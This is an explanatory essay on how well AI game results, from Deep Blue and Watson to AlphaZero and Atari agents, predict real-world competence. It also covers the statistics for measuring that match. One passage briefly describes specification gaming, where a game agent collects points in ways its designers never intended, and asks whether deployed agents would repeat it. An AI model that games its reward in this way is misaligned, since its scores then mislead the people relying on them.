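# How well game results have predicted the real-world abilities and failures of AI agents

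## What would it mean for a game result to predict behaviour in the real world?

Games have served as test problems for artificial intelligence (AI) since before computers could run the programs. Claude Shannon presented a design for a chess program in 1949. Three years later, Alan Turing played a game by following the instructions of his own chess program on paper, taking about half an hour a move. The textbook *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) traces the work that followed, from draughts, backgammon and chess to Go, poker and StarCraft. More recently, researchers have set language models to play Minecraft and Pokémon. Successes in these games repeatedly raise the question of what to expect from the system, or from others built like it, outside the game.

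### How an agent learns a game, and why researchers chose games

A game environment is a closed world with fixed rules and automatic scoring. An experimenter can reset it and run it again. An agent is an AI system that chooses actions in sequence to reach a goal. In a simple example, the agent starts on square 1 of a four-square corridor, with a coin on square 4, and can step left or right. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 1 and ends the game. Every other step gives 0.

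In reinforcement learning the agent learns by trial and error, becoming more likely to take actions that lead to more reward. One simple version, Q-learning, keeps a table with a number for each action on each square, all starting at zero. After every step, the number for the action just taken moves halfway towards the reward received plus 0.9 times the best number on the square where the agent landed. In the first game the agent wanders until it steps right from square 3, and the number for that action rises from 0 to 0.5. In the second game, stepping right from square 2 earns no reward but leads to a square whose best number is 0.5, so its number rises to 0.225, which is half of 0.9 × 0.5. In the third game the number for stepping right from square 1 rises too. From then on "right" has the higher number on every square, and the agent walks straight to the coin.

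Its score is now perfect. But if the agent starts on square 3 and the coin is on square 1, then without further training it will still walk right, because the table records squares and steps but not where the coin is.

Researchers had good reasons to work with games. Agents can play many games quickly. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported in 2022 that OpenAI Five, OpenAI's system for the team video game Dota 2, played the equivalent of 180 years of games every day for weeks. Progress is also hard to dispute, because the rules define a win and rating systems turn wins into a scale. Plaat puts a beginner at around 800 and a professional at around 2400 on the Elo scale used in chess. Researchers can also compare agents with human champions, who don't exist for tasks such as tidying a kitchen. In 1965, the Soviet mathematician Aleksandr Kronrod called chess the fruit fly of AI, meaning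 that it allowed quick experiments whose lessons might apply well beyond chess.

Game results may not hold in the real world. Games are convenient for testing AI agents because they have fixed rules, can be reset and give an undisputed score, but most work outside games has none of these features.

### Four predictions

Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, called games "a very convenient proving ground for us to develop our algorithms" in a 2018 interview with VentureBeat. Richard Socher, formerly chief scientist at Salesforce, later told the same site that AI had not become smarter than people by mastering chess, and that "it just got good at chess". Both can be right, because Hassabis was talking about methods and Socher about what a finished program can do. Much of the argument over games confuses the two, and it helps to distinguish four things that a game result might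 predict.

The boldest prediction is one of competence, that an agent that does well in the game will also do well at some task outside it. To test this, an evaluator runs the same agent, unchanged, on the outside task and compares the result with a standard fixed in advance, such as a human worker's success rate or that of a much simpler program. If the agent falls short, the prediction was wrong for that task. The evaluator has to name the task beforehand, because almost no result could disprove a claim as vague as "it can plan".

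A more modest prediction is that agents will rank in the same order at work as in the game. To test this, an evaluator has to measure several agents in both places, and the prediction fails if the two rankings are largely unrelated. Agents can keep the same ranking and still be bad at the work. Suppose three agents win 90, 70 and 50 per cent of their games and then complete 3, 2 and 1 per cent of a set of office tasks. The ranking holds, but none of them is good enough to use. There is some evidence that rankings hold up better than absolute scores. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports this result from experiments on eight agent benchmarks, in which evaluators ran only a selection of the tasks. But predicting leaderboard rankings from a selection of a benchmark's tasks is a smaller step than predicting performance at work from a game.

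A training method may work elsewhere even when the trained agent does not. To test this, researchers use the method to train a new system on a different problem and check whether it does better than existing methods. Go-Explore, designed at Uber, reached the top score in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, and according to VentureBeat, researchers then used it to improve the training of a real robotic arm. One such case shows that a method can transfer. It is much harder to find out how often methods transfer, because teams tend to publish successes and drop failures, and a failed attempt may be the team's fault rather than the method's.

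The remaining prediction is that a failure seen in a game will recur outside it. For instance, if an agent in a game collects points in a way its designers never intended (specification gaming), one may expect deployed agents to do the same. A case outside the game confirms the prediction only if it has the same cause. Evidence against the prediction would be a serious search that finds no such failure under the conditions that produced it in the game. If no failure appears in the game, that is little evidence that none will occur elsewhere, since the agent may have had no opportunity to fail in that way. Even if a failure recurs, its rate may differ. In *MANIGUARD* (2026), a safety benchmark for robot arms, three control programs ranked in the same order in simulated and physical trials in all four matched settings, and one program knocked an object over before opening a drawer in both kinds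 of trial. However, the rates of safety violations in simulation and on the physical robot were almost uncorrelated (0.09).

### Specialised agents and general models

Which of these predictions is worth making depends on the kind of system that earned the score. A specialised agent has trained only on the game it plays. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go professional Lee Sedol in 2016, takes in a board position and outputs a move, so it can't attempt an unrelated task such as editing a spreadsheet. Its win shows how good at Go a program can become by training on Go. For an agent of this kind, competence elsewhere is realistic only in closely related settings, such as a variant of the same game or a physical robot whose simulator resembles the room it works in. Its score is useful to outsiders as evidence about the method, and perhaps about the ways in which such agents fail.

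A general model, usually a language model, has trained on a wide range of data and plays the game only as a test. The same model can also fix software or answer customers, so it makes sense to use its game results to predict how well it will do such work and how it will rank against other models. Evaluators can check both predictions.

A general model's game score is harder to interpret than that of a system built for one game, such as AlphaGo. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets two conditions for inferring wider ability from a benchmark result: the model must not have trained on the benchmark's data, and it must have learned the concepts the benchmark is supposed to test. Few people outside the developer can verify the first condition for a popular game, because guides and replays are all over the internet. The result also depends on the harness, the software that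 gives the model its inputs, memory and tools and carries out its actions. The score can understate the model's ability if the harness is poor, or overstate it if the harness does part of the playing. The difference between the two kinds of system also shrinks if a developer trains a general model further on the game being tested, because its score then starts to rise from practice at that game, as AlphaGo's did.

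A game can also seem to predict real-world performance because both depend on general ability. If larger models are better at nearly everything, their ranking in a game will match their ranking at work even when the game adds no information of its own. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, looked for this problem in multiple-choice tests of common sense. They gave 23 language models from six families four such tests and eight tasks that ought to need common sense, such as tracking another person's false belief or understanding an indirect request. Then they checked whether the common-sense scores improved predictions of performance on those tasks beyond what model size and unrelated tests already allowed. The scores did so consistently for only a narrow subset of the tasks. Anyone who claims that a game ranks general models correctly should run the same check, because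 otherwise the ranking may only reflect model size.

### Performance and competence

Game victories impress people despite the wide gap between games and the real world, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017) explained why in a way that still holds up. People estimate one another's abilities from small samples. For example, a stranger who gives clear directions in the street can probably also explain how to pay on the bus. Brooks calls what the observer sees performance, and the wider ability the observer infers from it competence. He thinks people are mistaken when they watch a machine perform a task and then credit it with the competence that a person performing the same task would have.

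Brooks's example is a photograph of people playing Frisbee in a park. A person who can say what the picture shows can also say what shape a Frisbee is, whether it is edible and whether a three-month-old could play. The image-labelling systems of 2017 could produce the caption but could not answer those questions. Current general models that accept images answer them easily, so Brooks's description of AI systems as "incredibly narrow" is out of date. But it is still a mistake for an observer to assume that a machine that succeeds at one task must have the other abilities a person would have, even if a particular machine turns out to have many of them.

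Even for people, chess skill is only a weak guide to cognitive ability. *The Relationship between Cognitive Ability and Chess Skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) pooled 19 studies with 1,779 participants. The average correlation between chess skill and measures of cognitive ability was 0.24, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, so cognitive ability accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in skill. In 2018 Burgoyne and colleagues corrected a statistical error, which lowered the average to 0.22 and left two of the four abilities, acquired knowledge and processing speed, without a statistically significant link to chess skill. The difference between players and non-players is somewhat clearer. *Checking the "Academic Selection" argument*, a separate meta-analysis by Sala, Burgoyne and colleagues, found that chess players scored 0.49 standard deviations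 higher than non-players on skills related to intelligence, which would put the average player ahead of roughly 69 per cent of non-players.

So a person's skill at chess is a real but weak sign of other abilities, and it seems to be weakest among strong players, the group that played the famous matches against machines. In the 2016 analysis, chess skill had a correlation with fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, of 0.32 in samples of unranked players and 0.14 in samples of ranked ones. Part of that drop may be an artefact, because ranked players differ less from one another in skill, which lowers any correlation, and because the unranked samples consisted mostly of young people who took a chess test instead of earning a rating.

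A human win still supports a wider inference than a machine's, even though the correlation is only 0.22, because that figure covers only the ways in which people differ. It doesn't reflect abilities that every player in those studies shared, such as following a conversation, crossing a road and learning the rules of a new card game. An observer who sees a stranger win at chess already knows most of what matters about the stranger's other abilities, because the stranger is a person. With a machine, that background knowledge is missing, or at least someone has to establish it separately. The human figures do not carry over to AI systems either. Only measurements on AI systems can show how far chess skill goes with other abilities among them.

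A machine may not need every ability that a task requires of human players. Noam Brown, then a researcher at Meta, said in VentureBeat's article that programs have beaten people at the shooting game Counter-Strike since the 1990s, largely because of their fast reflexes and accurate aim. In theory, the game also demands teamwork, long-term planning and decisions under uncertainty.

### Measuring the match

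Predictive validity is how well scores on a test match the later or outside performance that the test is meant to predict. Measuring it requires a test score and a measure of real-world performance for each of several agents. The five invented agents below each have a game score and a success rate on some real task, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Agent | Game score | Real success rate | Game deviation from mean | Real deviation from mean | Product of deviations | Game rank | Real rank | Worst rank violation |
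|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.19 | −0.10 | −0.0190 | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.0210 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.0090 | 3 | 2 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.45 | −0.11 | 0.05 | −0.0055 | 4 | 3 | 0.15 |
| E | 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.31 | −0.20 | 0.0620 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The Pearson correlation, r, measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line. With x for the game score and y for the real success rate:

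r = Σ(x − mean of x)(y − mean of y) / √[Σ(x − mean of x)² × Σ(y − mean of y)²]

The means are 0.71 and 0.40. The products of the deviations add up to 0.0675, the squared game deviations to 0.172 and the squared real deviations to 0.085. So r = 0.0675 / √(0.172 × 0.085) = 0.0675 / 0.1209, or about 0.56.

The Spearman rank correlation, ρ, leaves out the sizes of the scores and compares only the two orders. When no agents tie there is a shortcut through the difference d between each agent's two ranks, which *H2RBench* (2026), a benchmark for robots, also uses:

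ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Agent A drops three places, from first to fourth, while B, C and D each gain one and E stays fifth. The squared differences are 9, 1, 1, 1 and 0, which add up to 12, so with n = 5 agents, ρ = 1 − 72/120 = 0.40. Gevers and Daelemans preferred this measure because people use benchmarks to choose between models, and that choice depends on how the models rank.

Spearman's ρ also has a weakness, which is that it ignores the size of the difference between agents' success rates. Swapping two agents that succeed 50 and 51 per cent of the time matters little to a user, while swapping two that succeed 30 and 55 per cent of the time is a serious mistake, but ρ may be the same in both cases. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the mean maximum rank violation to take account of this difference. For each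 agent, the measure takes the largest gap in real success rate between that agent and any other that the test places in the wrong order relative to it. It then averages these gaps across all agents, so 0 is the best possible value.

In the example, every wrongly ordered pair involves A. The game ranks A above B, C and D, which do better than A in reality by 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15. The largest gap is 0.25 for A, 0.25 for B, 0.20 for C, 0.15 for D, and 0 for E, which is last in both orders. The mean rank violation is the average of these, 0.85 / 5 = 0.17. For comparison, *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested five types of robot-control program on seven tasks in simulation and on real robots, and reported a mean rank violation of 0.018 and a mean Pearson correlation of 0.911.

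Someone who chose the winner of the game would be making the wrong decision here, even though a correlation of 0.56 sounds respectable. The winner, A, succeeds 30 per cent of the time in reality, while B would have succeeded 55 per cent of the time and an agent picked at random from the five would succeed 40 per cent of the time on average. The game is more useful for ruling agents out, since its worst agent is also the worst in reality.

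None of the three numbers measures how competent the agents are. If every real success rate were 15 percentage points lower, so that the best agent completed 40 per cent of its tasks and the worst 5 per cent, all three numbers would stay the same. A buyer who needs an agent that works, not just the best one available, has to look at the success rates themselves.

Five agents is also a very small sample. They can finish in 120 possible orders, and 31 of those would give a rank correlation of 0.40 or better, so a game unrelated to the task would produce a correlation this high about a quarter of the time. A single agent can also change the result a lot. Without A, the other four rank in the same order in the game and on the real task, with ρ at 1, the rank violation at 0 and r at 0.95. Excluding A might be justified if it had trained on the game and the others had not. It would then be a specialised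 agent in a comparison of general models, and a high game score with a mediocre result elsewhere would be expected. But the evaluator would have to know this and exclude A before seeing the real success rates, because dropping the agent that doesn't fit afterwards can make almost any test look valid.

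## Did the systems that won at chess, Go and Jeopardy! do useful work elsewhere?

The most famous game-winning systems were hardly ever tried on a second task in the form in which they won, so their game scores can't be correlated with scores on other work. Their makers did try to build on the victories, and in each case they could reuse the winning agent itself, the method behind it, or only its reputation.

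### Deep Blue

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, chose its moves by a procedure called minimax. It looked ahead through sequences of its own moves and the opponent's replies, scored the positions they led to, and then worked backwards, assuming that each side would choose what was best for itself. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) report in *Deep Blue* that the machine averaged 126 million positions a second in the longer searches of the match.

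Most of that speed came from 480 chips that could only play chess. Each contained an 8 × 8 grid of circuits representing the chessboard and evaluated positions by some 8,000 features built into the hardware, such as king safety and trapped pieces. The engineers could change how much a feature counted, but they could not add a new one to a finished chip. Such a machine could not have been put to other work. *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence*, by the historian Ensmenger (2011), recounts that IBM took it apart immediately after the match, when it had played six games in all.

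Deep Blue's chess chips sat inside an RS/6000 SP, a general-purpose computer that IBM also sold to other customers. The trade magazine IndustryWeek pointed out that IBM had not developed this computer to defeat Kasparov, and that more than 2,800 sites were using similar ones. This computer was the part of Deep Blue that was useful elsewhere, and its usefulness did not depend on chess. IBM's company history *Deep Blue* credits the machine with influencing financial modelling, data mining and drug development, but names no product and reports no measured gain. The most specific benefit it describes is better training software for chess players.

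At the time, IBM claimed on its match website that Deep Blue did not use AI. Korf (1997) objected to this in *Does Deep-Blue use AI*.

### Watson

IBM was much less modest about its next champion, Watson, which beat two former winners of the American quiz show Jeopardy!, Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, in 2011. The next day IBM announced in an advertisement that it was exploring uses for Watson in health care, finance, law and academia. Its chief executive, Ginni Rometty, later called health care the company's "moon shot". Lohr (2021), in *What Ever Happened to IBM’s Watson*, reports that David Ferrucci, the scientist behind the system, had warned his colleagues against promising too much. He told them that his team had engineered Watson to identify word patterns and predict answers to trivia questions, and that it might well fail a reading test for second-graders.

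The warning followed from how Watson worked. *WatsonPaths* (Lally, Bagchi and colleagues, 2017), which Ferrucci co-wrote, describes the system's core as a set of algorithms that match the question to passages containing candidate answers. That suits a quiz, where the answer is a short fact that somebody has probably written down. The paper adds that some important applications involve other kinds of questions.

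IBM and the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston tried to build a version of Watson that would read patients' records and the research literature and then recommend cancer treatments. Watson had trouble with doctors' notes and patient histories, and it could not access the data after the hospital moved to a new records system. MD Anderson ended the project after four years and $62 million, according to a public audit that Lohr cites. The project's leader, Lynda Chin, later told STAT, a medical news site, that even 10,000 lung cancer patients were too few to show which subgroups respond to which treatment. STAT's investigation appeared in Scientific American as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*.

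A second product, Watson for Oncology, did reach hospitals, more than 50 of them by the time of that investigation. Its recommendations came entirely from doctors at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, who told the system how to treat patients with given characteristics. Watson searched the literature only to supply background reading for a recommendation it already had, so the skill that won the quiz contributed almost nothing to the advice. Unlike quiz questions, some treatment questions also had no known answer. At a training session on bladder cancer that STAT's reporters attended, the doctors struggled to decide what Watson should recommend after six failed rounds of chemotherapy, because little evidence existed either way.

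Nobody independent had tested whether the product improved care. Most existing studies measured how often Watson agreed with a hospital's own doctors. Agreement ranged from about 33 per cent in Denmark, where the hospital decided not to buy the product, to 96 per cent for some cancers elsewhere. The STAT reporters observed that even perfect agreement would show only that the system could apply existing practice. In 2018 they obtained internal IBM documents that listed "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". Fortune (2018) reported that no patients had been harmed, that the trainers had used hypothetical cases instead of real ones, and that IBM disputed the account as inaccurate and out of date.

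By then more than a dozen partners and clients had stopped or cut back their Watson cancer projects, according to the trade magazine MM+M. IBM shelved Watson for Oncology at the end of 2020, and in 2022 it sold Watson Health's data and analytics business to the private equity firm Francisco Partners.

Some of the technology was useful elsewhere. At the University of North Carolina, Watson linked gene mutations mentioned in thousands of papers to patients' genetic profiles, and sometimes found treatments that the doctors might have missed. This was the medical task closest to what Watson had done on television, though IBM eventually dropped that product too. Businesses also answer customers' inquiries with Watson Assistant, which uses the kind of language processing that Watson used in the quiz. In 2021 the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence compared Watson's language services with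 those of Amazon, Microsoft and Google on standard tasks, and found Watson's as good or sometimes better.

Hospitals had bought Watson on its reputation. The oncologists in North Carolina had seen it on Jeopardy! and, Lohr writes, assumed it was an answer machine. IBM could have tested that assumption at low cost by starting with narrow demonstrations, such as predicting whether a patient would react badly to a particular drug. Martin Kohn, a former chief medical scientist at IBM Research, had recommended this, but said he was told he didn't understand.

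### How AlphaZero learns

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo led to more useful later work because of how its successors learned. AlphaGo first studied games between human experts and then improved by playing against itself. Its successor AlphaGo Zero started from random play, and AlphaZero then learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from only the rules. Hassabis (2026), the company's head, writes in *From games to biology and beyond* that AlphaZero mastered chess in hours and beat the best specialised programs. DeepMind reused the learning method but trained a separate network for each game, so a network trained on Go still could not play chess.

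AlphaZero consists of a neural network and a tree search. The network takes in a position and produces two things: a probability for each legal move, which is a first guess at how promising it is, and a value between −1 and 1, which is a forecast of the game's result for the player to move. Before each move the program explores the position in several hundred rounds. In every round it follows moves down the tree from the current position, choosing at each point the move with the highest score:

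score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average value the search has found so far after that move, P is the network's probability for the move, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries for all moves in that position, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. When a round reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the averages for the moves that led to it.

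Suppose c is 1 and there are two moves, A with a probability of 0.6 and B with 0.4. The search has tried A three times, with an average value of 0.1, and B once, with a value of 0.3. A scores 0.1 + 0.6 × 2 / 4 = 0.4 and B scores 0.3 + 0.4 × 2 / 2 = 0.7, so the next round tries B. If that round returns −0.1, B's average falls to 0.1 and its score to about 0.40, while A's score rises to about 0.44, so the search goes back to A. In this way, the search keeps shifting towards moves whose average values stay high as it tries them more.

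Say that after 800 rounds, 600 have gone through A and 200 through B. The search now favours A by 0.75 to 0.25, where the network had guessed 0.6 to 0.4. The program picks its move according to these proportions, plays on against itself to the end, and records the result z as 1, 0 or −1. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where v is the value the network forecast, p its move probabilities and π the proportions from the search. (A further term keeps the network's weights small.) The first part pulls the forecasts towards real results, and the second pulls the first guesses towards what the search concluded. A better network makes the next search better, which gives the network better targets to learn from.

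The loop works only if the program has exact rules, because it must know what position follows from each move it considers. It also needs fast simulation, because it examines hundreds of positions for every move over a very large number of games. The outcome, z, must be automatically checkable, because the program learns from it. In a paper summarised in NYU Tandon School of Engineering's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game*, Julian Togelius and colleagues similarly argue that planning systems depend on fast and accurate simulations, which the real world cannot provide at scale.

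MuZero, which DeepMind presented in full in 2020, relaxes the first condition. It learns a model that predicts the rewards, values and likely next moves for a sequence of imagined moves, and it searches inside that model without using the rules. To learn the model, it still has to play a great many real games with real scores.

### Other problems as games

DeepMind then looked for useful problems that it could put into this form. For AlphaTensor, in 2022, it chose multiplying matrices, the grids of numbers on which most scientific computing depends. The ordinary method needs eight multiplications for two 2 × 2 matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs seven, and applying it twice handles 4 × 4 matrices with 49. In AlphaTensor's game, the board is a three-dimensional array of numbers that encodes the problem. Each move subtracts a simple pattern corresponding to one multiplication,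 and the player tries to reduce the array to zero in as few moves as possible. Any completed game gives a correct algorithm. AlphaTensor got the 4 × 4 case down to 47 multiplications, though only in arithmetic where every number is 0 or 1. In ordinary arithmetic, it reduced the number of multiplications needed for a 4 × 5 matrix times a 5 × 5 matrix from 80 to 76. DeepMind also had it search for algorithms that ran fast on particular chips, and reported that these multiplied large matrices 10 to 20 per cent faster than commonly used methods.

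AlphaDev (2023) wrote short sorting programs as a game. Each move added one low-level instruction, and the score depended on whether the program sorted its test inputs correctly and how fast it ran. DeepMind reported routines up to 70 per cent faster for very short lists and about 1.7 per cent faster for lists of more than 250,000 items. The routines went into a standard library for the C++ programming language, so many programs now run them.

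AlphaProof, which Hassabis calls the "most direct descendant" of AlphaGo's architecture, treats mathematical proof as a game. The board is a statement written in Lean, a programming language for proofs, each move is a proof step, and the system wins when Lean verifies the proof. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and a geometry system, AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, enough for a silver medal. But people had to translate the problems into Lean first, and AlphaProof took up to three days on some of them, while human contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

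Video compression was harder to treat as a game because it has no winner. MuZero had to decide how strongly to compress each frame so that the whole video looked as good as possible within a size limit. DeepMind turned this into a contest by comparing each attempt with the system's own recent results on the same video and counting it as a win or a loss. On part of YouTube's traffic, MuZero reduced the amount of data by an average of 4 per cent at the same quality.

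These are real cases of methods transferring from games to other work, and two of them went into everyday use. Most of the gains are modest in percentage terms, although a few per cent matters a lot at YouTube's scale. The cases are weak evidence of how often such attempts succeed, because most failures go unpublished.

AlphaFold 2, the protein-structure system behind a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, did not use the AlphaGo method described above, although Hassabis presents it as a consequence of AlphaGo's success. It learned from protein structures that laboratories had already determined, with no self-play and no tree search. Its developers gained confidence from AlphaGo, and perhaps experience with large neural networks. More than three million researchers have used AlphaFold 2's database, so it is easily the most useful item on Hassabis's list.

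### Did language models inherit the method?

Developers now train language models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. For a mathematics problem, for example, the model writes many attempted solutions, a program compares each final answer with the correct one, and training makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely. AlphaZero learned in a similar way, from its own attempts and with an automatic check supplying the reward.

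Some evidence from Google DeepMind supports a direct link. Hassabis writes that the latest Gemini models use some techniques pioneered with AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and that Gemini's Deep Think mode reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad with an approach "inspired by AlphaGo". He doesn't specify which techniques, so it is hard to know how much of the original method remains.

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried a tree search modelled on AlphaGo and AlphaZero while developing R1, a reasoning model trained on problems with checkable answers, but its 2025 report lists the search among its unsuccessful attempts. The researchers explained that a language model has far more possible continuations at each step than a chess player has moves, and that they found it difficult to train a network to judge unfinished reasoning. They had success with a variant of PPO, an algorithm that OpenAI introduced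 in 2017 with tests on simulated robots and Atari games, and later used for its Dota 2 system. R1 therefore still draws on research on games, though not on AlphaGo's tree search.

Language models are trained on an enormous amount of human writing before their reinforcement learning starts, whereas AlphaZero began with random moves. In that respect they are closer to the first AlphaGo, which learned from human games.

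AI has since surpassed AlphaProof's silver medal. At the 2025 Olympiad, an experimental OpenAI model and Deep Think each solved five of the six problems, writing their proofs in ordinary language instead of Lean. Results in mathematics are unusually checkable, so this progress fits the view that AI advances fastest where outcomes can be checked. But it is not evidence that these models were built on AlphaGo's methods, since graders can check a proof regardless of how the model learned mathematics.

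### The racing fruit fly

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought that competition had spoiled chess as a research tool. A month after Deep Blue's victory, McCarthy (1997) wrote in *AI as Sport* that if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies for racing, they would have produced a little science but mostly "very fast fruit flies". McCarthy (1989) had already complained in a draft that chess programming had become more like a sport and a business.

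McCarthy objected that programmers had abandoned techniques human players use. Human players consider only a few promising moves, reject a move because a similar one failed in a similar position, and split the board into regions that they analyse almost separately. Early programs had versions of the first two techniques, but programmers later dropped them because faster computers could examine every move and tournaments rewarded only winning. McCarthy believed that harder problems would require all three, and he wanted tournaments with strict limits on computing power to encourage their use.

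According to Ensmenger, minimax appealed to chess researchers because it was easy to program and improved with every new generation of hardware, so they could show progress every year when much of AI could not. After a minimax program won the first American computer chess championships in the early 1970s, researchers almost completely abandoned the more selective alternatives. Ensmenger judges that computer chess produced little fundamental theory and that its main technique was of limited use on other problems.

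This seems right for Deep Blue. But Ensmenger was writing before AlphaGo, and he mentions that some researchers hoped Go would be more useful for research than chess because it offers too many moves for brute force. They turned out to be right. Plaat describes how work on Go led in 2006 to a form of tree search that samples some moves and skips others, which DeepMind later combined with deep reinforcement learning. AlphaGo learned to concentrate on a few promising moves, which is a version of the selectivity that McCarthy wanted back. McCarthy was wrong, or at least too confident, when he called splitting the board "absolutely necessary for Go", since DeepMind gave AlphaGo no separate mechanism for doing so. AlphaZero then used a method developed for Go to beat specialised chess programs built on decades of engineering.

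In the 2025 essay *The Second Half*, Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the economy had hardly changed even though AI had beaten the world champions at chess and Go and outscored most people in law exams. He thinks language models have overcome the narrowness of game-playing agents, so he does not blame it for this. Earlier agents trained by reinforcement learning in one domain did not transfer to another. OpenAI had planned to turn the whole digital world into game environments and solve them one by one. It built agents that played Dota and controlled a robotic hand, but never came close to one that could use a computer or browse the web. Yao's own language-model agent in 2019 needed millions of steps to improve at a single text adventure and then could not play the next one. He argues that these agents lacked the general knowledge that models acquire from reading and the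 ability to reason in words before acting.

Yao attributes the weak economic effect to differences between how researchers test agents and how people work. In a typical evaluation, the agent receives a task, works alone, gets an automatic score, and then starts the next task from scratch. An employee asks questions along the way and gets better at the job by remembering earlier tasks. An agent can therefore improve on these tests without getting much better at such work.

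The transfer of methods from games to other problems is a good reply to McCarthy and Ensmenger, who doubted that competitive game-playing would yield techniques of wider use. Yao would accept much of this reply, since he argues that AI methods have generally mattered more than the benchmarks on which they first succeeded. It is a weaker reply to Yao's question about the economy. AlphaZero's method has been applied to problems where someone could supply rules or plentiful practice and an automatic check, and most paid work offers neither. A hospital can't try a treatment on the same patient a million times, and it may wait years to learn whether the choice was right. Programming comes much closer to meeting these conditions because a computer can run and test code within seconds. Togelius and colleagues describe programming as a kind of game for that reason, and they attribute AI's success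 at it to extensive training on its structure and data.

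## What did high Atari scores say about an agent outside the games it was trained on?

Chess and Go programs each mastered one game, so researchers who wanted a test of general ability turned to the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977 with more than 500 games. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) connected learning programs to an emulator, which imitates the console on a modern computer. The agent receives the screen, a grid of 160 × 210 pixels, and chooses among 18 actions (nine joystick positions, each with or without the button pressed). Its reward is usually the change in the game's score. The emulator can run at 6,000 frames a second, 100 times normal speed. Outsiders had designed the games, so researchers could not invent tasks that suited their own algorithms.

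### The deep Q-network

DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN), published in 2015, made the benchmark famous. It uses Q-learning, like the agent in the four-square corridor, but Atari games have far too many possible screens for a table, so a neural network estimates a value for each action from the last few frames. Training adjusts these estimates much as the corridor agent adjusted the numbers in its table.

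To keep this process stable, DeepMind trained the network on random samples from a store of past experience and used a second copy of the network, updated less often, to estimate the value of the next screen. DeepMind also reduced every reward to −1, 0 or 1 so that the same settings would work in games with very different scoring.

Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) report in *From Pixels to Actions* that the deep Q-network beat earlier learning methods in 43 of 49 games and reached more than 75 per cent of a professional games tester's level in over half of them. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks, the network learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the wall so that the ball would bounce around behind it. Kumaran and Hassabis hoped that this kind of technology would lead to an app that could plan a backpacking trip through Europe. People can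 now ask AI assistants to plan such a trip, but developers built those assistants on language models, not on networks trained on Atari.

DeepMind used the same design and settings for all 49 games but trained a new network for each one. So each trained agent could play only its own game, even though the learning algorithm was general.

### How a few games can dominate an average

A point in Breakout isn't worth the same as a point in Pong, so researchers convert raw scores into human-normalised scores:

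(agent − random) / (human − random)

Researchers scale each game's score so that random button-pressing gets 0 per cent and the human tester gets 100 per cent, then average the results over all the games. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) presented the first agent to beat the human score on all 57 games of the standard set, with an average of 4,766 per cent.

| Game | Random | Human | Agent57 | Human-normalised score | Points added to the 57-game average |
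|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| James Bond | 29 | 303 | 135,785 | 49,582% | 870 |
| Time Pilot | 3,568 | 5,229 | 405,425 | 24,191% | 424 |
| Krull | 1,598 | 2,666 | 251,997 | 23,457% | 412 |
| Chopper Command | 811 | 7,388 | 999,900 | 15,191% | 267 |
| Skiing | −17,098 | −4,337 | −4,203 | 101% | 2 |

In James Bond the tester scored only 274 points more than random play, and the formula divides Agent57's score by that small difference. The top four games account for 41 per cent of Agent57's average. Skiing was one of the hardest games to learn, because the reward arrives only at the end of the run and the agent has to work out which of its earlier moves mattered. Agent57 passed the human score there after 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of continuous play. If it had learned nothing about Skiing, its average would have fallen by less than 2 points out of 4,766.

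MuZero has a higher average than Agent57, at 5,662 per cent, even though it falls short of the human score in six games and gets almost no points in one of them, Venture. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues therefore also calculated averages with every score above 100 per cent counted as 100, which puts Agent57 ahead by 100 to 90. So the ranking of the two algorithms depended on how their scores were averaged. The human scores may also understate how well people can play.

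Later agents needed less practice to reach high scores. The agent in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) scored about 862,000 at Asterix after 200 million frames, while Agent57 had scored about 2,800 after a billion frames.

### Small changes to the game

One reason to doubt the scores was that the same sequence of actions originally always produced the same game, so a program could score highly by memorising moves and ignoring the screen. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes such a program, the Brute, which had outscored the best learning method of its time in 45 of 55 games. The paper introduced "sticky actions", which give the emulator a 25 per cent chance at each step of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. With this change, the Brute's score at Space Invaders fell from 1,432 to 148, while the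 deep Q-network's barely changed, from 673 to 687. The network had learned to respond to the screen, but nobody could have inferred this from the original scores, because the Brute's was higher.

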